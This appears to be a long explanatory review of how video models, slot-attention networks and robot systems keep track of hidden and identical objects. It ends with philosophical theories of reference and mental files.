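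Further training changed what the V-JEPA 2 models kept of hidden objects. After 16,000 more steps with the usual kind of mask, ViT-L kept a moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds but still lost stationary ones. Mixing in masks that begin partway through a clip had the opposite effect, and the model tended to place a moving ball where it was last visible. Chicks' expectations, by contrast, did not change after thousands of examples of objects that jumped.

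These results come from simple computer-drawn scenes. Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC, a version trained to plan robot actions, or the newer V-JEPA 2.1. They also left out diffusion-based video generators and models with a built-in memory.

### How a benchmark score can rise without permanence

Xie and Alanwar trained ViT-H's predictor to expect a hidden ball to move with its box. This took only 3,000 steps on scenes in which balls enter boxes that later open. Before this training, the model predicted that the ball would be in a moving box in at most 5% of scenes. Afterwards, it did so in 100%, and it almost never predicted a ball in a box that had not held one. A high score was to be expected because the same program generated the training and test scenes, but the model also scored 85% to 97% on scenes with backgrounds from real video.

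The same training raised ViT-H's score on IntPhys-2019 from 84.2% to 93.3%. This could be because the model now represents hidden objects and so understands physics better. The researchers also trained versions without the lesson on hidden objects, which helps test that explanation. The benchmark columns give two scores for the same videos, one using a fixed number of visible frames and the other taking the lowest error across several frame counts.

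| Additional training for ViT-H | Ball in a closed box counted as "present" | IntPhys-2019, fixed frames | IntPhys-2019, lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | At most 17% | 84.2% | 70.0% |
| Filling in boxes after they open | 100% | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Similar scenes, without filling in boxes | At most 30% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Scenes in which nothing moves | At most 30% | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Scenes in which objects jump to random places in every frame | At most 30% | 88.7% | 91.0% |

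The third model scored as well as the second without learning that balls stay in boxes. Even the last model improved, although no object in its training scenes stayed in place between frames, so part of the gain must come from adapting to computer-drawn scenes. Which of the last two models ranks higher also depends on the scoring method, although Xie and Alanwar's lowest-error version does not reproduce published results.

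The IntPhys-2019 score can also fall while object permanence improves. In another experiment, the researchers added a coin to real videos of an open hand that then closed. A predictor trained on these clips learned to predict a coin whenever the hand had held one, even if someone had removed it before the hand closed. After the researchers also trained the encoder, using examples of removed coins, the model perfectly separated hidden coins from removed ones on eight new clips, but its IntPhys-2019 score dropped to about 30%, well below chance.

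A benchmark score is useful evidence of object permanence only alongside a direct test of whether the model keeps track of the hidden object. The model with the highest score in the table loses track of the ball as soon as the box closes, so it would be a poor choice for a robot that has to remember what it put in a drawer. A gain after training is also weak evidence without a control model that had similar training but wasn't taught permanence.

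### Models that predict pixels or tokens

V-JEPA 2 predicts activation vectors, whereas VideoMAE, an older model that Xie and Alanwar tested in the same way, fills in missing pixels. VideoMAE's large version reconstructed the biggest hidden ball for about 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions did not reconstruct it for that long.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B, from NVIDIA, predicts a video's next token from the earlier ones, much as a language model does with text. The researchers let a box close over a ball and measured how much more probable the model found a ball than an empty space when the box opened. They then subtracted the same measure for a control scene:

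$$\text{memory} = \left[\log p(\text{ball}) - \log p(\text{no ball})\right]_{\text{ball in box}} - \left[\log p(\text{ball}) - \log p(\text{no ball})\right]_{\text{control}}.$$

The test had two controls. In one, the box never contained a ball, and in the other, a ball left the picture just as the box closed.

| Box | Hidden for | Memory compared with a box that never held a ball | Memory compared with a ball that left the picture |
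|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

With only the first control, Cosmos would seem to remember the ball in all four cases. The second control shows that, when the box moved, the model predicted a ball if one had appeared anywhere in the scene. It had something like the label "this scene contains a ball" without linking the ball to the box. When the box was stationary, the model predicted that the ball was inside. The researchers cannot explain why the last two values are negative.

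V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos both failed when a ball was carried inside a moving box. Seven of the eight chicks that Wood and colleagues tested could follow an object carried behind a moving screen.

### Objects that leave the picture

An object can also go out of sight because the camera turns away. This matters for *world models*, video generators that people use to simulate an environment. If a cat is about to jump onto a bed when the camera turns away, the cat should be on the bed when the camera turns back.

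Lu, Zhu and colleagues tested 23 generators on scenes like this in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (June 2026). When models failed, they typically left the cat on the floor, as if time had stopped for it while the camera was elsewhere. Models had more trouble with objects that should have changed in place than with those that should have moved. Increasing model size did not help. The largest version of the generator Wan scored 0.62 for the state of returning objects, while a version with about a tenth of the parameters scored 0.66.

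A vision-language model calibrated against human judgements did this scoring. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a model can only assess whether a reappearance looks natural and cannot check where the object should have been by then.

In *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (September 2026), He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma solved this problem with 360-degree video, which records every direction at once. They cropped the recording to an ordinary view from which an object disappears, gave that view to a model, and asked for a second view that follows the object throughout. The full recording shows what the second view should contain. They tested 12 *4D models*, which take a video and produce the same moving scene from other viewpoints.

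All 11 models that could be compared before and after the object left the view did worse afterwards. For moving objects, the model 4DGT produced a recognisable version of the object in 96.2% of frames while the input showed it, and in 3.9% afterwards. GEN3C's rate fell only from 96.1% to 87.1%. GEN3C projects what the input has already shown into the new view before filling in the rest, and the other models that do this also did comparatively well. He et al. suspect that most models do badly because the main object rarely leaves the view in their training videos.

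A recognisable object in the wrong place would satisfy that measure, so it tests the label more than the individual. A second measure compares positions. If the object is a distance $d_t$ from its true place in frame $t$, and its average area in the picture is $A$, then

$$\text{continuity} = \text{average over } t \text{ of } \exp\left(-\frac{d_t}{\sqrt{A}}\right).$$

GEN3C fell from 88.5% to 64.6% on this measure. Constant errors of 0.12 and 0.44 object widths would give these scores. Across the models, continuity was only weakly related to whether the object reappeared (a correlation of 0.34), so a model that brings back the right kind of object may still put it in the wrong place. Some error is unavoidable because no model can predict that a cyclist will turn after leaving the picture.

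### Learning permanence from reappearance

Two studies from autumn 2026 tried to train permanence into video models on a larger scale. For *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 1.5 million animated clips, based partly on experiments with infants. A model receives the first half of a clip and has to generate the second. In one clip, three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front cup, and the turntable then makes a half turn. Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, showed the rotation correctly but then showed the wrong cup being lifted, the one now at the front. The researchers' own model showed the correct cup being lifted.

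Twenty people compared the outputs of 14 models without knowing which model had made each one. The trained model came third overall, and first by a wide margin among the four that continue a clip directly. The ranking does not show how much this training helped, because the comparison did not include the same model before it. The test clips also came from the same 150 templates as the training clips, so the result may not hold for new kinds of scene.

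The system in *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, October 2026) uses no labels or templates. It gives each object its own vector, or slot, and stops updating the slot's record of the object's appearance when the object seems to be hidden. A separate component keeps estimating the object's position and learns only from where the object reappears, a kind of experience that Wood and colleagues' first group of chicks never had.

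In rendered scenes with a fixed camera, iSEE assigned a returning object to its original slot after 86% of disappearances, compared with 32% for the system it was built on. It also did well when a cone covered an object and carried it away, a case where V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos failed. It scored 78.7 out of 100 for locating the object, close to the 81.0 of a tracker trained with human labels, while a baseline that left the object's position unchanged scored 41.9. iSEE's score fell to 46.3 when the camera moved, and on real driving videos it matched returning cars to their original slots only 48.4% of the time. It can also attach a hidden object's slot to a similar-looking object.

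## Building object tracking into a network with slots

Unlike an ordinary transformer, a network such as iSEE has a fixed set of vectors, called *slots*, each meant to represent one object. Most such networks learn which parts of a picture go together without anyone outlining or naming the objects.

### How slot attention works

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the mechanism that most of these networks use. An encoder first turns the image into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each small region. The mechanism then fills $K$ slots, $s_1, \dots, s_K$, as follows:

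1. It draws each slot's starting values at random. All slots share one distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns.
2. It compares every feature with every slot:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(x_i) \cdot q(s_j),$$

where $k$ and $q$ are learned maps that produce keys and queries of length $D$.

3. It divides each feature among the slots:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}, \qquad \text{with } l \text{ running over the slots.}$$

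4. It gives each slot the weighted mean of what it received, where $v$ is another learned map:

$$u_j = \frac{\sum_i a_{ij}\, v(x_i)}{\sum_i a_{ij}}.$$

5. A small recurrent network combines $u_j$ with the old $s_j$ to produce the new slot. The mechanism then returns to step 2, usually for three rounds in total.

Step 3 is the main difference from ordinary attention. In a transformer, each query's weights over the inputs add up to one, so two queries can attend fully to the same patch. Here, each patch's shares add up to one across the slots, so a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Researchers call this competition between slots.

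As an example, we can describe two patches from a red mug and one from a blue mug by how red each is, using the numbers 2, 1 and −2. Slot A happens to start at 0.5 and slot B at −0.5. To keep the arithmetic short, we let $k$, $q$ and $v$ leave the numbers unchanged, set $D = 1$, and replace each slot with its weighted mean in step 5.

| Patch | Score with A | Score with B | Share for A | Share for B |
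|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red mug, 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Red mug, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Blue mug, −2 | −1 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.881 |

The new slots are

$$s_A = \frac{0.881 \times 2 + 0.731 \times 1 - 0.119 \times 2}{0.881 + 0.731 + 0.119} \approx 1.30, \qquad s_B = \frac{0.119 \times 2 + 0.269 \times 1 - 0.881 \times 2}{0.119 + 0.269 + 0.881} \approx -0.99.$$

In the next round, slot A's shares of the three patches become 0.990, 0.908 and 0.010. A small chance difference in the starting values has grown until the slots clearly separate the mugs.

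The network learns useful maps $k$, $q$ and $v$ by being trained to rebuild the image from the slots. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, then combines the pictures according to the masks. On simple rendered scenes, Locatello and colleagues compared the resulting groups of pixels with the true objects using the *adjusted Rand index*, which is 0 for chance agreement between two groupings and 100 for perfect agreement. Slot attention scored 98.8, while a plain network that filled the slots without competition scored 60.4.

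### Why slots are interchangeable

If slot A had started at −0.5 and slot B at 0.5, A would have ended up with the blue mug and B with the red one. Nothing else would have changed. In general, for any reordering $\pi$ of the slots,

$$\text{SlotAttention}(X, \pi S) = \pi\, \text{SlotAttention}(X, S).$$

Slots are useful because any slot can hold any object. No slot specialises in one kind of object, such as mugs, and the network can run with more slots than it had in training. Locatello and colleagues compare slots to object files because all slots store information in a common format.

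An object file also has to stay with its object, but their experiments used only still images. If a network drew new starting values for every frame of a video, your mug could be in slot A in one frame and slot B in the next. The slots would correctly list the objects in each frame, but nothing would connect one list to another.

Identical objects are hard to separate even within one frame. Two patches with the same features get the same shares in every round, so the mechanism could never put them in different slots. The encoder therefore adds position information to the features. As in ordinary vision transformers, identical mugs end up in different slots only because they are in different places or have different surroundings.

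### Carrying slots through a video

Video models deal with the first of these problems by starting each frame's slots from the previous frame's. In the usual design,

$$Q_t = \phi(S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = \text{SlotAttention}(X_t, Q_t),$$

where $S_{t-1}$ are the slots from the last frame, $X_t$ the features of the new one, and $\phi$ a learned *predictor* meant to anticipate how the objects will change. SlotContrast, a 2025 model, also has a training objective that makes each slot resemble its own successor in the next frame more than it resembles any other slot.

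*Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested what the predictor contributes, using real clips from the YouTube-VIS collection. It scored the models in two ways. The first score is computed on each frame separately and measures whether the model divides up the picture correctly, while the second is computed over the whole video and also requires each object to stay in the same slot.

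| Model | Frames scored separately | Whole video scored at once |
|---|---|---|
| Slots found afresh in every frame | 41.7 | 12.1 |
| SlotContrast | 41.9 | 32.1 |
| SlotContrast with $Q_t = S_{t-1}$ | not reported | 33.0 |

Finding the objects from scratch in every frame works as well as SlotContrast within a single frame but loses track of which object is which between frames. Carrying the slots over restores most of that tracking. Copying the old slots unchanged (last row) did as well as using a learned predictor, since the difference of 0.9 is within the variation between training runs. Li and colleagues conclude that the predictor mostly keeps the slots in the same order and does not simulate how objects move.

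They then built a system with no learned component for time at all. It finds slots afresh in each frame and computes how different each new slot is from each old one,

$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos(s_{t-1,i},\, s_{t,j}).$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total mismatch. On MOVi-D, a collection of rendered scenes, this system beat SlotContrast by 15.7 points, but on YouTube-VIS it scored 30.1 to SlotContrast's 32.1. SlotContrast may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained it with batches of 8 clips instead of the original 64.

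Removing the predictor hurt performance in at least one model. In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) gave VideoSAUR, an older video model, a better decoder and then removed its predictor. They measured *mean best overlap*, which takes each true object, finds the predicted region that overlaps it most, and averages the overlaps. The score fell from 59.8 to 43.7. Cutting the slot-attention rounds from two to one lowered it to 42.8, but cutting them to none lowered it only to 47.8. This odd pattern suggests that VideoSAUR was hard to train with the new decoder, so the drop from removing the predictor may not mean that the model needed to predict motion.

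### Tracking, or finding whatever looks the same?

A copied slot can contain both what your mug looks like and where it was. In the next frame, the patches most similar to the slot join it. If somebody slides two identical mugs around, only the stored positions can match each mug to its slot. This can work if the mugs move a short distance between frames and never come close together, the condition Liu and Lee set for a fair shell game. Copying slots would then be a simple form of tracking, because each mug's path would determine its slot.

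If the slots mostly encode appearance, the method fails to tell identical objects apart. Matching two mugs correctly has a total cost of $C_{11} + C_{22}$, and swapping them has a total cost of $C_{12} + C_{21}$. For identical mugs, all four costs are close to zero, so a change in lighting could decide the pairing. Li and colleagues' scores do not show how much their slots depend on position. They may depend on it too little, because the system uses features from DINOv2, the image model whose late layers tended to merge identical cars.

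Sabri and colleagues tested an extreme form of matching by appearance, in which they computed the slots once, from the first frame, and reused them unchanged for the rest of the video. A decoder with access to the current frame's features assigned each patch to the slot that fitted it best. They trained the network only on still images. Over 36 frames, its overlap score fell by 1.4%, compared with 14.7% and 19.5% for decoders that received only the slots and therefore kept placing objects in their starting positions.

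These frozen slots scored 60.8 on YouTube-VIS, compared with 41.5 for the best earlier video model. VideoSAUR reached 59.8 with the same decoder, so most of that gap comes from the decoder rather than from freezing the slots. Refreshing the slots in every frame raised the score to 62.8, partly because it picked up objects that appeared later in the video.

A frozen slot is only a label, because it holds no record of where its object has been. Sabri and colleagues acknowledge that identical objects can confuse their system. If such a system can match models built to preserve identity over time, the benchmark mostly contains objects that a model can tell apart using a good description of each. Reported gains on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence of tracking, even though the score penalises a model whenever two objects swap slots.

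### When an object goes out of sight

Carrying slots forward creates a new problem when an object disappears. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, illustrate it with a kayaker hidden behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot still competes for features, so it has to receive some, and it gradually fills with features of the hull. When the kayaker reappears, the old record is gone and a different slot represents the kayaker.

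Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-State Slot Attention*, trace part of this to step 4 of the algorithm. Suppose that a hidden object's slot gets only 5% of every patch in a picture. Dividing by the slot's total removes any trace of how little it received, so the slot takes in an average of the whole picture at full strength. Their correction multiplies each weight by the square root of the original share:

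$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_l a_{lj}}\,\sqrt{a_{ij}}, \qquad \text{with } l \text{ running over the patches.}$$

A share of 5% now shrinks the weight to about 22% of its former size, while a share of 95% leaves it nearly unchanged.

TSA, short for Temporal Slot Activation, instead learns when to leave a slot alone. For each slot and frame, it computes an activation $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1. If $\tilde{s}_t$ is the slot that ordinary slot attention would produce, the model stores

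$$s_t = \alpha_t\, \tilde{s}_t + (1 - \alpha_t)\, s_{t-1}.$$

When $\alpha_t = 0$, the old record stays unchanged. The same number also reduces the slot's influence on the decoder, because otherwise the network could still use the kayaker's slot to help rebuild the water. The network learns when an object is visible without visibility labels. It is trained to rebuild the video, with one penalty for keeping slots active and another for activations that are neither high nor low.

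Nguyen and colleagues tested TSA on OVIS, a collection of long, crowded videos in which objects often hide one another. They used HOTA, a score out of 100 that rewards a model both for finding objects and for keeping their identities apart. TSA reached 36.2, and the best earlier slot model 8.1. A separate analysis of one training run divided the objects by how long they were out of sight:

| Time out of sight | TSA | SmoothSA, the best earlier model here |
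|---|---|---|
| Never | 36.6 | 7.2 |
| 1–10 frames | 30.3 | 4.7 |
| 11–20 frames | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| More than 20 frames | 23.7 | 3.7 |

TSA's lead is already large for objects that never disappear, so preserving hidden objects cannot explain most of it. The penalty on active slots is a more likely cause, since it stops spare slots from splitting visible objects. Without that penalty, TSA scored 7.5 in another test. TSA does seem to preserve hidden objects somewhat better, keeping 65% of its score after the longest absences, compared with 51% for SmoothSA.

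### Separating what an object looks like from which object it is

An ordinary slot must change whenever its object turns or the light shifts, so that the network can use it to rebuild each frame. But it should also change as little as possible between frames, so that it can be matched to its successor in the next one. Tran and colleagues argue that this conflict contributes to *slot swapping*, in which objects switch slots partway through a video.

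Their network gives each slot two vectors. A *local state* $\ell_t$ describes how the object looks now, and the decoder uses it to rebuild the frame. An *identity state* $e_t$ changes more slowly. A recurrent network updates it from the local state, but the researchers block the training signal for identity from reaching the local state, so each vector can specialise. The two come together when the network looks for the object in the next frame:

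$$q_t = e_{t-1} + T(\ell_{t-1}, X_t),$$

where $T$ is a learned component that uses the object's last appearance to estimate its current one.

With both changes, the model scored 55.0 on the whole-video Rand index for YouTube-VIS, up from 46.0 for the best earlier model. Experiments on the rendered scenes of MOVi-C show that the changes do different things:

| Version | All pixels | Objects only |
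|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 53.3 | 65.5 |
| Weaker updates for slots with small shares | 71.2 | 57.6 |
| Separate identity state | 57.7 | 70.2 |
| Both | 68.6 | 67.6 |

Separating the states gives a consistent but modest gain of 4 to 5 points. Correcting the weights produces the larger improvement over all pixels.

The two vectors resemble the two parts of an object file. Unlike a visual index, however, the identity state is a description made of the features that change slowly, and two mugs from one mould share those features. Training pushes each slot's identity state away from every other slot's, even when the objects look alike, which favours storing information besides appearance. Whether the network can do so depends on the features it receives, and Tran and colleagues concede that their encoder may not distinguish visually similar objects well enough.

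### One mug in three slots

The designer has to choose the number of slots in advance. If there are seven slots and the scene contains two mugs, the five extra slots still have to receive something. Some divide up the background and others take a handle or a rim, so three slots may end up representing one mug. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) points out that competition encourages slots to specialise, but the algorithm has no step that merges two slots that have settled on the same object.

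They added a step that merges them. Let $p_n$ and $q_n$ be the shares of patch $n$ that two slots receive, and let $P$ and $Q$ be each slot's total over all patches. The overlap between the slots is

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{I}{P + Q - I}, \qquad \text{where } I = \sum_n p_n q_n.$$

The network repeatedly merges the pair of slots with the greatest overlap, averaging their vectors in proportion to how much of the picture each covers, until no overlap exceeds a threshold. In a model called DINOSAUR, this raised the mean best overlap on a standard set of photographs from 44.0 to 47.8. Adding the step to an already trained model, without retraining it, raised the score to 46.0.

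Merging slots by overlap keeps two identical mugs separate when they stand apart, because their slots cover different patches. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2023 video model called SOLV instead merges slots whose vectors are alike, which would tend to combine the two mugs into a single record. That would be a failure to individuate, the most basic ability that tracking requires.

The usual scores do not penalise both kinds of mistake equally. Chatzisavvas and colleagues found that merging raised the objects-only Rand index from 32.2 to 64.1 on one set of rendered scenes. They do not count this as a success, because that index gives higher scores to models that leave objects joined together.

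### The case against slots

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on slots has spent too much effort on a problem that other methods have largely solved. *Segmentation models* outline every object in a picture, whatever its kind. Cutting out each object and encoding it separately gives one vector per object without slots, and the number of vectors varies with the number of objects in the scene.

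One study compared two segmentation models, HQES and SAM, with the best slot models on single images from MOVi-C and MOVi-E. FT-Dinosaur, the strongest slot model overall, had been trained on these datasets, while the segmentation models had not.

| Model | MOVi-C, Rand index | MOVi-C, best overlap | MOVi-E, Rand index | MOVi-E, best overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Dinosaur (slots) | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
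| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

HQES's outlines were also more useful for recognising objects in pictures with misleading backgrounds. An image classifier recognised 78.5% of objects when it used HQES's outlines to focus on the object, compared with 71.5% when it used FT-Dinosaur's. Finding the right object among all the outlines remained difficult.

These numbers are hard to dispute as a guide to engineering, but they are less decisive about learning. Segmentation models train on images with the objects already outlined, while slot models have to discover what counts as an object. Slots are therefore still useful for studying whether a network can learn this without being shown. Rubinstein and colleagues themselves recommend more work on how people perceive objects.

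The comparison also covers only still images. In video, a segmentation model also needs a tracker, such as the one in SAM 3, to link an object's outlines from frame to frame. The strongest evidence for slots in video is iSEE, which performed nearly as well as a tracker trained with human labels when the camera was fixed, but slot models are still far from reliable on harder footage.

### Robots with a list of objects

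Instead of hoping that a network will learn to keep objects apart, an engineer can write the list of objects into the program. OCC4M, a robot system that Jedlicki, Dieudonné and Yang (2026), in *OCC4M*, built at Harvard, extends the division of labour in Track, Then Bind to a robot arm. SAM 3 finds objects of each named kind, such as "grey container", and the program converts their places in the picture into places in the room. It then updates a list of tracks, each with a permanent number:

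- It predicts where each tracked object should be if it keeps moving at the same speed, and matches it with a detection of the same kind within 12 centimetres.
- It starts a new track for any detection without a match.
- It keeps a track when its object is missing, along with the last place where the camera saw it.
- If an object disappears beneath a nearby cover, it records that the cover contains the object. The object's presumed place then moves with the cover.

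This procedure is nearly the reverse of matching slots by similarity. It uses appearance only to identify an object's kind, and uses place and motion to determine which individual it is. A language model reads the list once and picks the numbers of the objects it needs, and a separate controller with no memory handles the movements.

Jedlicki and colleagues compared using the list with giving a vision-language model the full sequence of recorded images. The table shows how often each system identified the right objects and places in 50 simulated episodes per task.

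| Task | List of tracks | Recorded images |
|---|---|---|
| Put a cube where a vanished cube used to be | 100% | 100% |
| The same, after the robot has moved 30 cm | 100% | 0% |
| Take the cube that moved second and put it where the first mover started | 98% | 28% |
| Find the cover hiding the red cube after somebody shuffles identical covers | 88% | 74% |
| Sort cubes by their original colours after all have turned blue | 100% | 0% |

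The list-based system used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than the Gemini 3.7 Flash used by the image-based system, so its lead cannot be due to a better language model. Some of the zeros have simpler causes than a failure to remember. In a separate run of the test, the image-based system's typical error after the robot moved was 28.8 centimetres, about the distance the robot had travelled, so it probably pointed to the object's old place in the picture. In the colour task, it often returned incomplete plans, and because the cubes changed colour without moving, remembering their places was enough.

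The shuffled-cup task tests tracking most directly. In trials with a real robot arm, the researchers hid coloured cubes under three cups, shuffled the cups and asked for the one over the red cube. OCC4M chose correctly in 17 of 20 episodes (85%). The model that worked from images was right 25% to 30% of the time, no better than guessing, even when it received every frame.

Tracking an object also lets the robot respond to changes during an action. In one demonstration, somebody moved the chosen cup about 20 centimetres while the arm was reaching for it. The program updated the cup's position without querying the language model again, so the instruction still applied to the same cup, and the robot picked it up.

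These advantages depend on engineers supplying OCC4M with the height of the surfaces, the kinds of object to look for and how close counts as a match. The experiments used small, orderly scenes. Each track stores a single best guess, so the system cannot return "unknown" when two look-alikes might have changed places, as Santore and Shapiro's algorithm could. OCC4M chose the right cups for both parts of a two-part task in 85% of episodes, but the real arm completed both parts in only 45%.

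A robot that returns to a room after several days has a harder problem, because it has not seen the paths. Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026), in *Which Objects Stay?*, present a system called HiPer that learns how likely each individual object is to stay where it is. It represents this with two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Each day that an object stays adds 1 to $a$, each departure adds 1 to $b$, and the estimated chance that it will stay one more day is

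$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Suppose two mugs both start with $a = 19.4$ and $b = 12.6$, which gives each a 61% chance of staying put. If one stays put for 20 days, its chance rises to 76%. If the other moves every second day over the same 20 days, its chance falls to 57%. (These figures leave out HiPer's allowance for detection errors.) When HiPer recognises a mug in a new place, the mug keeps its numbers, so the record belongs to that individual mug and not to a spot on the shelf or to mugs in general.

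HiPer's weak point is recognising the mug. With no path to follow, it relies mainly on appearance and gives some weight to how close an object is to the old place. In simulation, it correctly recognised 61% of moved objects, but only 3% when the researchers removed the appearance information. Relying on appearance also led it to wrongly match 93% of new objects to earlier ones. Canh and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator, which draws every object of a type from the same model. In scans of real rooms, HiPer wrongly matched 60% of new objects. If somebody replaced your mug with another from the same mould, HiPer would probably give the new one your mug's history.

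## What makes a representation refer to one particular thing

HiPer might mistake an exact copy for your mug and keep adding to the old record. Whether that record is still about your mug depends on what makes a record refer to one thing rather than another. Philosophers have three main answers, which they worked out mostly for names and thoughts.

### Three theories and two mugs

On the *descriptive view*, a name or record refers to whatever fits the information its user associates with it. The view holds that competent users associate each name with a description that fits only one thing, or fits one thing best. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held versions of this view, which Koch sets out in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025).

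Two mugs from one mould are a problem for the descriptive view, because no description of their looks fits only one of them. Adding a location, as in "the white mug on the left", picks out one mug until somebody swaps them, and then the description fits the other. Adding history works better, since "the white mug that was on the left at noon" still fits the first mug after the swap. The descriptive view can therefore deal with duplicates, but only for a system that represents where things have been. The frozen slots of Sabri and colleagues, for example, do not contain this information.

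The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different problem: people can refer to things they are ignorant or mistaken about. In Koch's version, Martha lives on a remote island and has never heard of Barack Obama until someone tells her that he was not born in the United States. She can now ask who Obama is and whether the story is true, and her questions are about Obama even though the only thing she has heard about him is false. Some philosophers still defend the descriptive view by changing the kind of description it relies on.

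Kripke proposed a *causal view* instead. Parents name a baby and talk about the child to their friends, who pass the name on. Someone who learns the name "Richard Feynman" through such a chain can refer to Feynman without being able to tell him from another physicist, because the chain leads back to him. On this view, a record of a mug refers to the mug that caused the system to create it. If someone swaps the mugs unseen, a record that places your mug on the left is wrong about your mug, whereas on the descriptive view it might be right about the other one.

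Gareth Evans thought that Kripke had picked the wrong causal connection. For Evans, a name refers to the main source of the information that people associate with it. On Kripke's account, HiPer's record would presumably go on referring to your mug, but on Evans's, it would eventually refer to the copy instead, as the robot added more and more information from the copy.

A simple causal view also makes it hard to explain mistakes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, cause a certain neural state. If the state refers to whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Similarly, HiPer's record would be about either mug. On the *functional view*, a state refers to what evolution or training selected it to respond to, so a frog that reacts to a bee has made a mistake.

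Millière and Buckner combine this with two conditions: the state must carry information about the thing, and the system must use that information. Researchers can test the first with a probe and the second with an intervention. Passing both tests does not establish that the state can misrepresent the thing, because that depends on the state's function.

On the functional view, a robot that switches from your mug to the copy makes an error if training rewarded it for staying with one marked object, but not if training rewarded it for fetching any matching mug. But your mug was probably not in the training data, so training can at most have given the robot the general function of following whichever object it started with. A causal link, made when the robot first saw your mug, has to determine which object that is. The functional view therefore has to be combined with the causal view to explain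 reference to individual objects.

### Mental files

Philosophers call a belief like Brenda's about Bill at Disneyland a *singular thought*, and one like Sally's a descriptive thought. One popular theory is that people have singular thoughts by using *mental files*, which resemble object files but can last for years and can start from hearsay. *Mental Files* (Murez and Recanati, 2016) describes three components: the file itself, the information in it, and the relation to an object that determines what the file is about. Most of the information can therefore be wrong. *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought* (Murez et al., 2020) gives the example of a file on Patrick, a wombat, that describes him as a groundhog named Patricia. You could also have two files containing the same information, one for Patrick and one for an indistinguishable twin, or one for each of two identical mugs.

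Files are also meant to explain how people combine what they know, as Goodman (2024) sets out in *Mental Files*. Suppose somebody has two beliefs,

$$a \text{ is chipped}, \qquad b \text{ holds coffee}.$$

Suppose a person believes that $a$ is chipped and that $b$ holds coffee. It follows that something chipped holds coffee only if $a$ and $b$ are the same mug. Adding a third belief, $c = d$, helps only if the person takes $c$ to be $a$ and $d$ to be $b$. If taking them to be the same required two more beliefs, those would need others in turn. At some point, the mind has to treat two beliefs as being about one thing without a further belief that they are. Putting both facts in one mental file would do this. In language models, a binding ID shared by two facts does a similar job.

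The philosopher John Perry extended the idea to beliefs over time. On the first day of a class, a teacher might write a card for each student, such as "first seat on my left, red sweater, born in Ottumwa". By the next class, the teacher has crossed out the seat, changed the sweater to the past tense, and used the rest to recognise the student. The later belief continues the earlier one because it developed from the earlier one through an effort to keep track of one person. Believing that today's student is the same as last week's is not enough, because somebody could form that belief without any such connection.

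Pylyshyn proposed visual indexes as a way to connect such files to the world. If people could pick things out only by description, each description would depend on other concepts, and nothing would tie them to actual objects. An index avoids this problem because an object's visible features cause the index to attach to the object, but the index doesn't describe those features. Pylyshyn compared it to the word "that", which a speaker can use to pick out a thing before knowing what it is.

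According to Murez and Recanati's summary, Santiago Echeverri objects that the link between an index and its object is not purely causal, because vision has to group regions and separate the object from its background before the index can attach. Vision can get this wrong, so it is already representing the scene as being a certain way. The same objection applies to an image model that has to group patches before it can follow an object.

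The psychologist Brian Scholl doubts that people in Pylyshyn's tracking task follow each target as an individual. When experimenters name each target at the start, people can rarely say afterwards which target had which name, although they still know which objects were targets. Scholl compares this to keeping a finger on each of two objects and then not knowing which one the left finger started on. *The Mental Files Theory of Singular Thought* argues in reply that a name may be just another piece of information in the file, and people remember such information poorly while tracking.

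A shell game has only one target, so a model that identifies the target cup has also identified which individual it is. With several targets, a model could distinguish them from the other objects but lose track of which target is which, so a test of a network should check the identity of each one.

### Problems with files

Having a file does not guarantee a singular thought. Goodman argues that a description can control a file. For example, you might start a file on whoever keeps borrowing your mug, collect clues in it, and discard any that turn out to concern somebody else. The file would refer to the borrower, whoever that is. So a file-like structure in a network would not show that the network can refer to individuals other than by description. Murez and colleagues add that the good psychological evidence for object files in vision does not show that all thought about individuals works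 the same way.

Other critics find the idea of a file confused:

- People usually take beliefs to be made of concepts. If your concept of the mug is a file, and the file contains your belief that the mug is chipped, then each is part of the other.
- The belief that the mug is beside the teapot could go in the mug's file, the teapot's file or both. The choice should affect how people reason, but file theorists have seldom looked for evidence of this.
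- If a file takes information from only one source, such as sight, there is good reason to assume that all of it concerns one object. But people readily combine what they see of a mug with what others tell them about it.

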